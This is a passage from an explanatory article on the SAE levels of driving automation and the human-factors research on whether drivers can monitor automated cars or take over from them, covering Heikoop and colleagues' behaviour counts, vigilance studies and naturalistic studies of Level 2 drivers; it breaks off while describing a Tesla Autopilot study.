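# What automated driving asks of human drivers and what drivers can deliver

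## What does each level of driving automation ask of the driver?

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do some or all of the driving, continuously rather than for a moment in an emergency. In private cars it works only on some roads and some of the time, so they still need a driver. Depending on the system, the driver must either watch the road while the car steers and controls its speed, or be ready to take back the wheel at short notice after doing something else. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long doubted that people do either job well. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, a study from Delft University of Technology, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) counted the behaviours each level of automation requires and concluded that the higher levels require more than drivers can feasibly do.

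The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the classification in 2014. The levels run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where no one ever needs to drive.

### One trip at four levels

The example here is a forty-minute trip, mostly on a motorway, in four versions of the same car. One has no automation, and the others have a Level 2, a Level 3 and a Level 4 system, each designed only for motorways. The crash scene in minute 25 and the sleeping passenger in minute 36 are based on examples from SAE International.

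| Minute | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: local roads | Drives | Drives | Drives | Drives |
| 6–35: motorway, apart from the two events below | Steers, controls speed, watches the road | Watches the road and the car's steering and braking | May look away; stays awake, in the driver's seat and able to drive | May sleep |
| 15: a strip of lorry tyre lies in the lane | Sees it and steers round it | Sees it, judges whether the car will avoid it, and steers if not | Nothing, if the system works as designed | Nothing |
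| 25: police divert traffic round a crash | Follows the officers' signals | Sees the scene and takes over unprompted | Notices the takeover request, looks up, works out the scene and drives | Nothing; the car copes or stops safely |
| 36: the exit | Leaves the motorway | Takes over unprompted | Takes over when the request comes | Drives on if awake; if not, the car stops safely by itself |
| 37–40: local roads | Drives | Drives | Drives | Drives, once awake |

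The Level 2 driver does less with hands and feet than the Level 0 driver, but has to see just as much and also guess what the car is about to do. That guess is the hard part in minute 15. A driver who steers too readily gets little use from the system, but one who waits for proof that the car hasn't detected the tyre may be too close to avoid it.

### The duties behind the numbers

SAE International builds the levels on the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. It includes steering, speed control, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. Choosing the destination and the route falls outside it. Each level divides this task differently between person and machine:

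- Level 0: the driver does all of it. Automatic emergency braking does not alter the level, because it intervenes only for a moment.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the car either steers or controls speed. The driver does the rest and supervises.
- Level 2, partial automation: the car does both. The driver still has to complete the watching and responding, decide when the system is fit to use, and take over at once whenever necessary.
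- Level 3, conditional automation: the car does the whole dynamic driving task within set conditions. The person need not supervise, but must resume driving on request.
- Level 4, high automation: the car does the whole task within set conditions and also reaches a safe state without human help. Anyone on board is a passenger while the system is running.
- Level 5, full automation: the same as Level 4, on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage.

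The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, light and other circumstances for which the maker designed the system. A Level 3 system must monitor these limits and must not operate outside them. SAE International does not require this of Level 2 systems, so the driver has to know the limits and judge whether the car is within them. Even at Level 3, it can be hard for the driver to recognise where the limits are. In one of SAE International's examples, a car cannot detect the lane lines for a short stretch and continues using its map and the vehicle ahead. A little later the lines fade again for longer, and the car issues a takeover request. The road would look much the same to someone glancing up at the start of either stretch.

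A takeover request is the signal that the driver must resume driving; regulations also call it a transition demand or a request to intervene. The person who must respond is the fallback driver (SAE International's term is "fallback-ready user"). Under SAE's 2021 wording, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, with no exact figure given.

The simplest Level 2 systems on sale in late 2026 combine lane centring with adaptive cruise control. Others, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, allow hands-free driving on approved motorways. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also works on city streets under the driver's supervision. Level 3 systems are far rarer and typically drive in slow motorway queues. Mercedes-Benz withdrew its Level 3 system in January 2026.

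### The break between Level 2 and Level 3

At Level 2, the driver must watch the road throughout and act without being prompted, because the system may fail to detect a hazard, such as a tyre in the lane, and so give no warning. At Level 3, the system takes over monitoring the road. The absence of a warning is supposed to mean that the system is handling the driving, and the driver may rely on that.

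SAE International describes the driver's duty at Level 3 as receptivity rather than monitoring, and compares it to noticing a fire alarm without having kept watch on it. The fallback driver must respond to more than the system's requests to intervene. If a front tyre bursts, the driver must feel the car pull to one side and intervene, even without a request. However, the driver need not notice if the glass falls out of a door mirror. The driver must also stay awake at Level 3, whereas Level 4 allows sleep.

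At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must still watch the road as carefully as in an ordinary car. This doesn't require staring ahead without a break. SAE International accepts that drivers of ordinary cars glance at road signs and the radio while still watching the road well enough to drive.

Level 3 and Level 4 differ in what happens when the person fails to respond. Some Level 3 cars can pull onto a clear hard shoulder by themselves, and others may simply stop in their lane. No Level 3 system can guarantee a safe outcome everywhere it operates, and one that could would be Level 4. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the same vocabulary, distinguishes trips on which a person will need to drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety" from those on which a person will need to do so "in order to reach your destination". At Level 4, the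 sleeper in minute 36 wakes up late in a parked car, but at Level 3 the same nap removes a safeguard because the design depends on the person to respond.

SAE International's levels of driving automation describe different ways of dividing the driving between the person and the system. They do not rank systems by merit or sophistication, so a higher level does not mean a safer system. The manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent, and no outside test can establish it. The design also defines the person's role, so a fallback driver who falls asleep is still the fallback driver.

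The latest revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), includes an explicit note that it is not a safety standard. It also has new short descriptions of the levels that state the human's role prominently. Level 2 is now described as support "with continual driver supervision necessary", and Level 3 as automated driving that requires a human to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. The new wording is clearer for buyers, but it still only describes what the driver must do. Three older ideas from psychology frame most of the research on whether anyone can do it.

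### Skill, rule and knowledge

In 1983 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on the safety of industrial systems, divided human action into three kinds according to the mental work involved. Skill-based behaviour is practised and automatic. A driver holds the lane round a gentle bend while talking to a passenger, and could not explain afterwards how. Rule-based behaviour follows a rule that the person consciously recalls, as when a red cross lights up above the lane and the driver moves out of it. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no known rule fits. If a car's lane-centring system starts to follow old, half-erased markings towards a barrier, a driver who has never met this before must work out what the car is doing and then what to do about it.

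An action can move from one kind to another. A learner changes gear by reciting steps, and a year later does it without thinking. Heikoop and colleagues are concerned with the reverse, in which skills and rules that automation leaves unused can decay until the driver has to reason them out again. Reasoning takes longer than habit, which is acceptable when planning a route, but a driver who has just received a takeover request may not have time for it.

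### Demand and capability

Ray Fuller, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, set out the task-capability interface, a model of when drivers lose control, in *Towards a general theory of driver behaviour* (2005). It compares the demand of the driving task, *D*, with the driver's capability at that moment, *C*. Demand depends on the road, the weather, other traffic, the vehicle and, above all, its speed. Training and experience set the upper limit of capability, while tiredness, alcohol, distraction or lack of effort reduce it. The driver keeps control while *C* is greater than *D* and loses it when *D* exceeds *C*. Losing control does not always cause a crash, since another driver may brake or the road may be empty.

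Demand is what a system's design requires of the driver at a given moment, and supply is what the driver can and will do at that moment. Supply includes willingness because Fuller counts motivation and effort as part of capability. An able driver who picks up a phone at Level 2 therefore supplies less than the system requires.

Demand and capability have to be compared moment by moment, because averages can mislead. Over the whole Level 3 trip the work is light. In minute 24 the person has almost nothing to do, so low capability does no harm. In minute 25 demand jumps to that of a crash scene. If the person needs ten seconds to put down a book and understand the road, and the car allows seven, demand exceeds capability for three seconds, however well the person normally drives. (The figures are invented.) In ordinary driving, people keep demand below capability mostly by slowing down when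 things get difficult. An automated system sets the speed, so a driver who is not watching has given up that control, at least until the takeover.

A weakness of Fuller's model is that no instrument measures demand and capability in the same unit. If a loss of control is the only evidence that demand exceeded capability, the model can explain any crash afterwards without being able to predict it. Experimenters can test the model by varying either demand or capability independently, for instance by giving the driver less time to take control, and measuring how performance changes.

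### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, offered an explanation for why engineers design jobs that people do badly. The short paper is about process plants and aircraft cockpits, but writers on car automation still cite it.

Her argument starts with designers, who see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. They automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, so nobody chooses the operator's tasks for their fit with human abilities. In a highly automated plant, the remaining tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

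Both duties are harder than they look. According to vigilance research cited by Bainbridge, even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The assignment is also odd, since the designer installs the automation because it outperforms the operator, then relies on the operator to judge whether it is performing properly.

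Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and knowledge of how the process behaves, which people build up by controlling it and seeing the results. It also requires an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which plant operators used to form by arriving well before their shift. Automation removes the practice and involvement that produce all three. Yet the operator takes over when something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

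At SAE Level 2, the driver has both of the tasks that Bainbridge said automation leaves to people, monitoring the system and handling emergencies. Level 3 gives the monitoring to a machine with an alarm. Bainbridge considered this remedy too, but asked who would notice if the alarm itself failed. The Level 3 driver must still handle emergencies, but now without a current picture of the road.

The parallel with Bainbridge's operators is not exact. They were trained professionals, and a plant often gives them minutes to respond, while a private driver may have only seconds and no special training. But the owner of a car with a motorway system still drives at both ends of the journey, as in the trip above, and so keeps the everyday practice that control-room operators can lose. It is less clear how far that practice carries over to taking control on the motorway. Driving on local streets maintains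 steering and braking skills, but it gives drivers no practice in looking up from a book at motorway speed and finding a police officer waving in the road.

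## How large is the mismatch when the required behaviours are counted?

Heikoop and colleagues tried to count the behaviours that each level of automation requires of a driver. They made a grid of SAE International's six levels and Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour, and looked for a count for each of the eighteen cells. They could use published documents for Level 0, but for the other levels they mostly had to reason from the definitions, and they had less information as the automation increased.

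### A driver fresh from the test

The count starts with a person who has just passed the basic driving test in a European country and drives a car without automation. Heikoop and colleagues chose this person over an average or ideal driver because the test sets a minimum that everyone with a licence should meet.

The skills come from a 2006 document on assessing test candidates by CIECA, an international association of driving-test authorities. Heikoop's team extracted 128 skills from it. The document's seven categories include preparation (such as checking the oil level and tyre pressure), steering and braking, and dealing with traffic (such as when merging).

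The rules come from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that sets common rules of the road across much of Europe. The count excludes the parts that concern only governments and covers 151 main rules, in 37 articles, that apply directly or indirectly to motorists. Many of these have sub-rules, which bring the total to 254. The rules include keeping to the correct side of the road and registering the car, as well as changes from 2014 that allow for automated driving systems.

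Knowledge-based behaviour was harder to count, since it is what a driver does when no habit or rule fits. As a stand-in, the researchers took the content of advanced driving courses, which prepare people for unfamiliar situations. They found no common European list for such courses either. They therefore worked from two overviews of driver training, split broad subjects such as skid control into parts, and removed anything that the basic skills and rules already covered. That left 65 behaviours, among them reading the road, recognising a skid, handling road rage and understanding one's own limitations. (The list in their appendix has 64 rows. One row covers recovery from two kinds of skid, which may explain the difference.)

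This part of the baseline does not quite match the driver it describes, because someone who has just passed the test has usually not taken an advanced course and so lacks some of the 65 behaviours even without automation.

### From Level 0 to Level 5

Heikoop and colleagues produced the following table. A range means that the number depends on the system or on where it can drive.

| Behaviour | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
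|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 128 | 114 to 127 | 114 | 43 to 114 | 0? to 40 | 0? to 39 |
| Rule | 254 | 250 to 255 | 250 | 66 or 69\* to 250 | 29? to 51 | 0? to 29 |
| Knowledge | 65 | 65 to 81 | 81 | 34?! to 81 | 0 to ?! | 0? |

The asterisk marks the number of rules that apply if the car has a crash. A question mark means that the level involves situations or definitions that nobody yet knows. An exclamation mark is a warning that decayed skills and rules may add to the knowledge-based total. In the original, a heavy line separates Level 3 from Level 4. The person is the fallback at the levels to the left of the line, and must at times do everything in the Level 0 column.

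There was too little research on how automation changes a driver's whole set of skills to base a count on, so for Level 1 the researchers looked at eight assistance systems then on sale and worked out which behaviours each one takes over. Automatic emergency braking takes over a single skill, while adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the car ahead, takes over several. The researchers added no new skills to the count because basic driving courses did not yet cover the systems. They treated SAE International's definition of the level as a further rule for the driver, which can raise the number of rules by one, but the number falls as the car takes over duties such as keeping a safe distance.

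Knowledge-based behaviours increase instead, from 65 to as many as 81. A driver with an assistance system has to coordinate with it, understand which part of the driving it is doing, and know when it is safe to do something else. For Level 2, the researchers reused the largest changes they had found at Level 1.

At Level 3, the number of behaviours required of the driver depends on the operational design domain. In the widest domain, the car does nearly all the driving and the person needs only 43 skills, such as checking the tyres, lights and windows before setting off. The 66 remaining rules, such as those on registration and loading, stay the same on every trip, and three more apply after a crash. The 34 knowledge-based behaviours concern the car itself and the driver's understanding of their own behaviour. If the system works only in traffic jams, the driver may still need every behaviour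 in the Level 2 column.

Heikoop and colleagues admit that most of their figures for Levels 4 and 5 are speculative. The owner of a Level 4 car probably still has to check it before a trip, but the rule that a driver must be physically and mentally fit may no longer apply. For Level 5, they question whether the car would take over responsibility for the ban on littering.

The number of skill-based and rule-based behaviours falls from left to right, while the number of knowledge-based behaviours rises by about a quarter and then falls too. The rise supports Bainbridge's point about process plants that partial automation gives people new work as it takes away the old. But the rise depends on sixteen added behaviours that the researchers do not list in full. The few they name include coordinating, cooperating and collaborating with the system, and it isn't obvious that these are three separate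 behaviours.

### The gap at a takeover

The demands on a Level 3 driver are low while the system is driving and return to those of Level 0 when it hands over. Heikoop and colleagues do not subtract one from the other, but the subtraction is the simplest way to put a size on the mismatch they describe. For a system with a wide domain it gives:

| Behaviour | Required at Level 0 | Required while the system drives | Difference | Share of the Level 0 total |
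|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 128 | 43 | 85 | 66% |
| Rule | 254 | 66 | 188 | 74% |
| Knowledge | 65 | 34 | 31 | 48% |

While the system is on, the driver of such a car does not use about two thirds of the listed skills, but the design depends on the driver being able to use them again when the system switches off. This fraction does not measure how much ability the driver has lost or how many takeovers will fail. No takeover calls for all 128 skills. In minute 25 of the trip described earlier, when police divert traffic round a crash, the driver must brake, steer and follow an officer's signals, but need not reverse or park.

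In another respect, two thirds is too low. The 43 skills that remain in use are ones like checking tyres, which do not help a driver who has just looked up from a book at motorway speed. Nearly all the skills that involve moving the car are among the 85. The percentage therefore depends a good deal on how many tasks like tyre checking CIECA happened to include in its list.

For a system that works only in traffic jams, the same subtraction gives 14 skills and 4 rules. There is no shortfall in knowledge-based behaviours, because the driver needs 16 more than at Level 0. The mismatch at Level 3 can therefore range from 14 to 85 skills.

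Heikoop and colleagues base their conclusion on the wide domain. They argue that after long use of a Level 3 system, an attempt to take back control "may be futile" because the driver has not used most of the necessary skills, rules and knowledge in that time. They call the human's role as fallback misplaced.

They also object to the order in which cars take over tasks, because drivers first get help where they need it least. The lower levels automate accelerating, braking and steering, which most people do well, and leave the harder parts of driving until later. This leads to a proposal to reverse the order. The objection fits motorway systems better than assistance in general, because the researchers' example of something people are notoriously bad at is parallel parking, and automated parking is one of the low-level systems in their inventory.

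The researchers also worry about the levels beyond the heavy line in the table. SAE International does not expect a person to intervene at Level 4, and the researchers infer from their numbers that a person would by then be almost completely unable to do so. The fallback threshold would become a "point-of-no-return", and even a gradual step down to a lower level of automation could be hazardous. That would be a serious problem for a car that always ran at Level 4 and then one day dropped to a lower level. The worry is less convincing for the Level 4 car in the earlier example, because its owner drives on local roads at both ends of every trip. The researchers partly concede this, noting that the first Level 4 and 5 cars will probably work only in strictly limited conditions, which would also limit the loss of skill.

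### Problems with the count

The most obvious weakness, which Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge, is that every item counts as one, whether it is steering or checking the oil. They suggest that later work should weight tasks by importance or frequency. The lack of weights matters more because the items differ in size. In the knowledge-based list, six rows deal with skids, while "reading the road" is a single row. Twelve rows are about driving at night, including dimming the dashboard and wearing anti-reflective glasses. If the compilers of the source material had been less interested in skids and more interested in junctions, the totals would be different even though the task of driving had not changed.

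Some items also seem to be in the wrong row of the table. Getting enough sleep before a night drive is not knowledge-based behaviour in Rasmussen's sense, and steering techniques such as palming the wheel look more like skills. This makes the rise from 65 to 81 hard to interpret, since the sixteen additions may be different in kind from the other 65.

The assumption that assistance systems require no new skills is also doubtful, since the lack of a course doesn't show that drivers have nothing to learn. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, describes a 2020 analysis that found special training for drivers of self-driving vehicles could be worthwhile, though it need not become part of the driving licence. If such training teaches skills, the top row of the table should include some additions as well as subtractions.

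There are also smaller oddities at the lower levels. The figure of 127 skills at Level 1 appears to come from automatic emergency braking, which does not raise a car to Level 1. The Level 2 figure, 114, is the same as the lowest figure for Level 1, even though a car that both steers and controls its speed ought to take over more skills than a car that does only one of these.

A deeper problem with the Level 3 range is that its two ends measure different things. At the wide end, 43 is the number of skills the driver needs while the system is driving. The 114 at the narrow end can't mean the same, because a Level 3 system in a traffic jam also does the whole dynamic driving task, and a person reading in a queue uses no more driving skills than a person reading on the open motorway. The 114 makes sense only as the number of skills the driver needs over the whole trip, most of which lies outside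 the system's domain.

The range was also added later. Heikoop and Hagenzieker presented the first version of the study, *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (2018), at a conference on driver distraction in Gothenburg in October 2018. It gave single figures at Level 3, 43 for skills and 33 for knowledge. Its other figures for skills and rules match those of 2019. Its knowledge figures are one lower from Level 0 to Level 3 (64, 80 and 33, where the later table has 65, 81 and 34), so a single extra item seems to have carried through the columns.

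The change at Level 3 is more important. In 2018 there was a definite drop in skills between Level 2 and Level 3. In 2019 the drop ranged from zero to 71 skills, depending on where the car can drive, but the conclusion about the fallback driver stayed almost word for word the same. The later version also has the separate category for behaviours that depend on the driver, and the objection to automating easy tasks first. The researchers called quantifying the knowledge-based figure for Level 3 "guesswork" in 2018 and "arbitrary" in 2019.

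Counting the required behaviours once for each level may be the wrong approach. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), a simulator study, makes the general point that drivers change the level in operation by switching functions on and off, and that this changing level matters more for everyday safety than the car's fixed level. In the forty-minute trip, the Level 3 car is at Level 0 for nine minutes and again after the takeover in minute 25, so one number per car cannot show how its driver's needs change during the trip.

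### From unused to unavailable

Heikoop and colleagues describe their result as a mismatch between supply and demand. But both numbers in the subtraction are demands. The design requires 43 skills while the system is driving and up to 128 when it stops. The researchers did not measure supply, the skills that drivers actually have at the moment of a takeover. To reach their conclusion they need an argument of roughly this form:

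1. While a Level 3 system is driving, the person does not exercise most driving skills.
2. At a takeover, the person may need any of those skills at once.
3. Skills that a person has not been exercising are no longer available, or not quickly enough.
4. So at a takeover the design requires more than the person can supply.

The table supports the first step, and SAE International's definition of Level 3 supports the second. The table does not address the third step, for which the researchers cite Bainbridge and later writers on automation. They list the lack of any empirical test among the limitations of their study.

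Ordinary driving shows why the count alone doesn't support the third step. Someone who drives by hand for half an hour on a motorway doesn't reverse, park, start on a hill or give way at a roundabout. The same subtraction would give a large gap for this driver too, yet nobody concludes that leaving the motorway is beyond human ability. Something about automation, beyond the number of unused skills, must make those skills harder to recover.

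Heikoop and colleagues have two problems in mind but do not distinguish between them. The first occurs within a trip, when someone who has been reading has no current picture of the road and must rebuild it in seconds. The second is that skills decay over months or years for lack of practice. One problem can occur without the other. A commuter who drives to the motorway every morning and then reads may keep every skill and still be slow to respond to a takeover request.

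The distinction also clears up the confusion in the Level 3 range. Readiness within a trip depends on what the driver is doing just before the takeover request, and the gap is large even for a system that works only in traffic jams. Decay over months depends on how much the person still drives overall. That gap is large only if the system drives nearly everywhere, and the Level 3 systems that reached customers did not come close to that. The figure of 85 is therefore much too high as evidence of long-term skill loss among present drivers. It is more relevant to the driver's situation in the last minute before a takeover, although even there it counts skills rather than seconds.

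Driving examiners disagree about the third step. Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues (2020), in *A practitioner’s View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners*, reported a two-hour discussion with eleven Dutch examiners in September 2018. Some feared that drivers who relied on automation for steering and braking would lose these basic skills, and with them the ability to do anything more difficult. Others thought that the skills for special manoeuvres would survive. The examiners had seen many drivers, but mostly people about to get a licence, whose skills one would not expect to have decayed.

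### What later work adds

The six researchers behind the 2019 count returned to it in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), a summary of their wider project. The paper places the critical gap around Level 3 and says that the mismatch has by now become "an obvious statement". This restatement gives no independent support because it comes from the same people. They had planned a large simulator study of how personality affects workload and the quality of takeovers. Because of the pandemic, they instead ran two single-participant studies, with the lead researchers as the participants, to check which measurements would work. Even the full study would have tested how people respond to a takeover request, not whether the numbers in the table are right.

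*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop with eleven experts from universities, applied research, industry and government. Calvert was also one of the six researchers of 2019. The participants saw clear mismatches between the task and drivers' abilities at Levels 2 and 3, and agreed that it was unrealistic to expect a Level 3 driver to intervene. They also feared that drivers would lose skill, and thought existing driving tests were out of date. The breadth of the group gives these views some weight, but they are opinions, and the workshop opened with a presentation on the researchers' own concept of human control.

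Calvert and Zgonnikov write that a Level 3 driver must stay vigilant at all times, and the Dutch examiners associated Levels 3 and 4 with an increasing amount of monitoring, but SAE International requires no monitoring at either level. Experts who find Level 3 unrealistic may in part be rejecting a harder job than the one SAE defines. Still, if specialists misread the driver's role in this way, ordinary buyers are likely to misread it too.

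The most direct study of how people use a Level 3 system is *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues. In November 2024, the researchers imitated an automated lane keeping system, a kind of Level 3 system for motorways, in real Dutch traffic jams. Each participant sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and pedals and watched the road on a screen while a hidden professional drove. Participants could switch on the supposed system below 60 km/h, received takeover requests, and said aloud what they were thinking. All ten were professional driving assessors who train examiners, and the analysis covers the eight whose recordings were usable.

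The researchers had told the assessors that they could take their eyes off the road, but the assessors mostly kept watching the traffic. They also stayed physically ready and tried to anticipate when they would have to take over. By the 2019 table, they behaved more like Level 2 drivers than like people using only 43 skills. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that an assessment of such drivers should cover how they manage the system and foresee conflicts, as well as how they react to a takeover request. This supports the idea that automation adds new tasks.

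Ordinary owners might not stay as alert. The assessors were experts who drive more than 20,000 kilometres a year, and each session lasted only two to three hours, including the drive to find a jam. They also had to talk about the traffic, which naturally made them look at it. They responded to requests by pressing buttons and never controlled the car, so the experiment could not show whether they would have driven well afterwards.

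Drivers may not be able to sustain this kind of attention. The examiners whom Heikoop and colleagues brought together in 2018 were unusually well qualified to judge, since part of their job is to sit beside a candidate and watch for the moment when they must step in. They disagreed about the loss of skills, but all agreed that such monitoring is very demanding and takes extensive training, and that it would not be viable to train everyone to do it.

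## Can people keep watching a system that rarely fails?

A Level 2 driver has to catch failures that come without warning, but on most trips the system doesn't fail. When the strip of tyre appears in minute 15 of the earlier trip, the driver may not have needed to correct the car for weeks. Psychologists have studied how people watch for rare events since the Second World War.

### Mackworth's clock

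Wartime radar operators on anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss more echoes the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a watch should last. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test to find out and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). In the test, a pointer moved round a plain white dial with no numbers, one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, it jumped two steps instead. The person watching sat alone for two hours and had to press a key at each double jump.

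Mackworth's subjects missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that, even though a double jump is easy to see for anyone looking out for it. This decline in how often people detect rare signals the longer they watch is called the vigilance decrement. Most of the decline came early, and then it levelled off. At the end of two hours, people still caught roughly seven jumps in ten.

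Critics of Level 2 often state the finding more strongly than this. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) says engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep monitoring for extended periods, and concludes that a design that depends on it is dangerous. Mackworth's figures support a weaker claim, that people who monitor for a long time get worse at it. Whether they get too bad at it to supervise a car depends on how often the car fails and how much time the driver then has to react. In Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner suggests that a driver may have only a second, less than a pilot usually has.

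### Why detection falls

Psychologists still disagree about why people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. According to resource theory, watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than the mind can restore it. People do report that such tasks are tiring and stressful, which would be surprising if the tasks were merely dull. If the theory is right, people should miss more signals and get worse faster when the task is more demanding.

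Others blame underload, or having too little to do. In 2002, the British ergonomists Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed a version of this explanation called malleable attentional resources, in which a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit the task. On this view, a driver with little to do has less attention to give, and the capacity does not recover in time when demand suddenly jumps.

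Young and Stanton had drivers in a simulator compare pairs of rotated figures on a screen whenever they had attention to spare, and measured how many they got right per second of looking. Drivers looked at the figures for longer as the car did more of the driving, but their rate of correct answers fell. The drop fits shrinking attentional capacity, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people with plenty of time don't hurry.

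Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a third account in 2015. They argued that the mind wanders by default and that keeping it on a dull task takes effort, which weakens over time. On this account, the driver has as much attention as before, but more of it goes to unrelated thoughts, such as what to cook for dinner.

The accounts lead to opposite remedies. If watching depletes attention, drivers should have less to watch or watch for shorter periods, but if underload is the cause, they need more to do. Mind-wandering also makes attention harder to measure, because a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

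### Hazards in a simulator

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether the decrement appears in a car. Participants sat for 40 minutes in a simulated car that held its lane and speed. They passed other cars waiting at junctions, most of which stood clear of the road, though a few stuck out into the lane. Participants knew that the automation could not detect the cars that stuck out, and they had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever they saw one.

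*Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2018) reports that 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of a drive than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly. They also found the monitoring difficult and stressful, which fits resource theory better than an explanation based on boredom. Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot* describes an early flight-simulation experiment with a similar pattern, in which people were more likely to detect an automation failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten.

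Greenlee's team then tried to separate overload from underload with 60 drivers, most of them students. Waiting cars appeared every two seconds for some drivers and every four for others, and either alternated between left and right or appeared on a random side. Rice University's *Warning* (2019) reports that drivers detected at most about 88% of hazards in the first ten minutes, and that detection fell by 7 to 21% by the end. Drivers caught fewer hazards when the cars appeared more often or on a random side, which the researchers took as evidence of overload.

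That conclusion goes a little too far. Under resource theory, detection should decline more steeply over time in faster traffic. Faster traffic lowered detection throughout the drive but did not measurably steepen the decline. Even the slower condition required a judgement every four seconds, which is more like inspecting parts on a conveyor belt than supervising a car on an empty motorway. Real drivers may therefore still suffer from underload, even if those in the simulator were overloaded. Drivers also pressed the button wrongly less often as time went on, so part of the decline in detection may have come from growing caution about pressing it.

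The percentages do not apply directly to real roads either. In the second experiment, each waiting car appeared through fog for about a third of a second, so a driver who glanced at a mirror could miss it. Real hazards usually stay in view for longer. But a dangerous car appeared every 40 to 75 seconds on average, while a Level 2 driver may cover thousands of miles between failures, and people generally miss a larger share of rare signals than of common ones. The participants had also handed in their phones, so they could not be distracted by them.

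### What drivers do on real roads

Drivers on real roads have their phones with them, and several research teams have filmed how drivers use them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on two of these studies.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo S90 saloons to 29 commuters near Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Analysts reviewed video of motorway driving and noted visual-manual activity, which meant holding or using a phone, pressing buttons, eating, grooming or reaching for something. Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Drivers in the last group, Group C, also differed from the others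 because the researchers had recruited them for their high motorway mileage and given them an introduction that stressed the system's benefits. The earlier groups had heard more about its limits.

| Group and weeks | Time with visual-manual activity, driving manually | The same, with Pilot Assist | Hours driven with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
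| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B started out more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight this had reversed. The reversal is weak evidence of growing complacency because, as the last column shows, it rests on very little data. Group B's 24.7% is a share of about 36 minutes, which amounts to nine minutes of activity, nearly all of it eating, grooming and the like. A single meal by one driver could account for much of that. Group A's figure rests on about eleven minutes.

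IIHS writes in its summary of the research, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), that all three groups did these things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The table does not support this for the month as a whole. The averages weighted by hours are about 11% with the system and 14% without it for group A, and about 11% and 12% for group B.

The evidence from group C is firmer. These drivers used Pilot Assist for 26 hours and were busy with something else for about a third of that time, roughly twice as much as when driving manually. The difference appeared from the first fortnight but was statistically significant only then. Being busy also does not necessarily mean looking away from the road. Group C spent less than 1% of its time with Pilot Assist actively operating a phone, and much of the remaining busy time holding a phone or pressing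 buttons, including those on the steering wheel. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and they may choose easy stretches where they would have felt free to do things like eat even when driving manually.

The vigilance decrement cannot explain much of this behaviour, because the average trip in the Volvo data included only 13 minutes on a motorway, and Mackworth's subjects took about half an hour to show their decline. The Volvo drivers could still pay attention but had chosen to direct some of it elsewhere, which in Fuller's terms is a shortfall of willingness.

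The companion study shows people learning how little attention a system requires. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. At that time, the car measured attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected no force for a while, it displayed a reminder, then sounded escalating alarms, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

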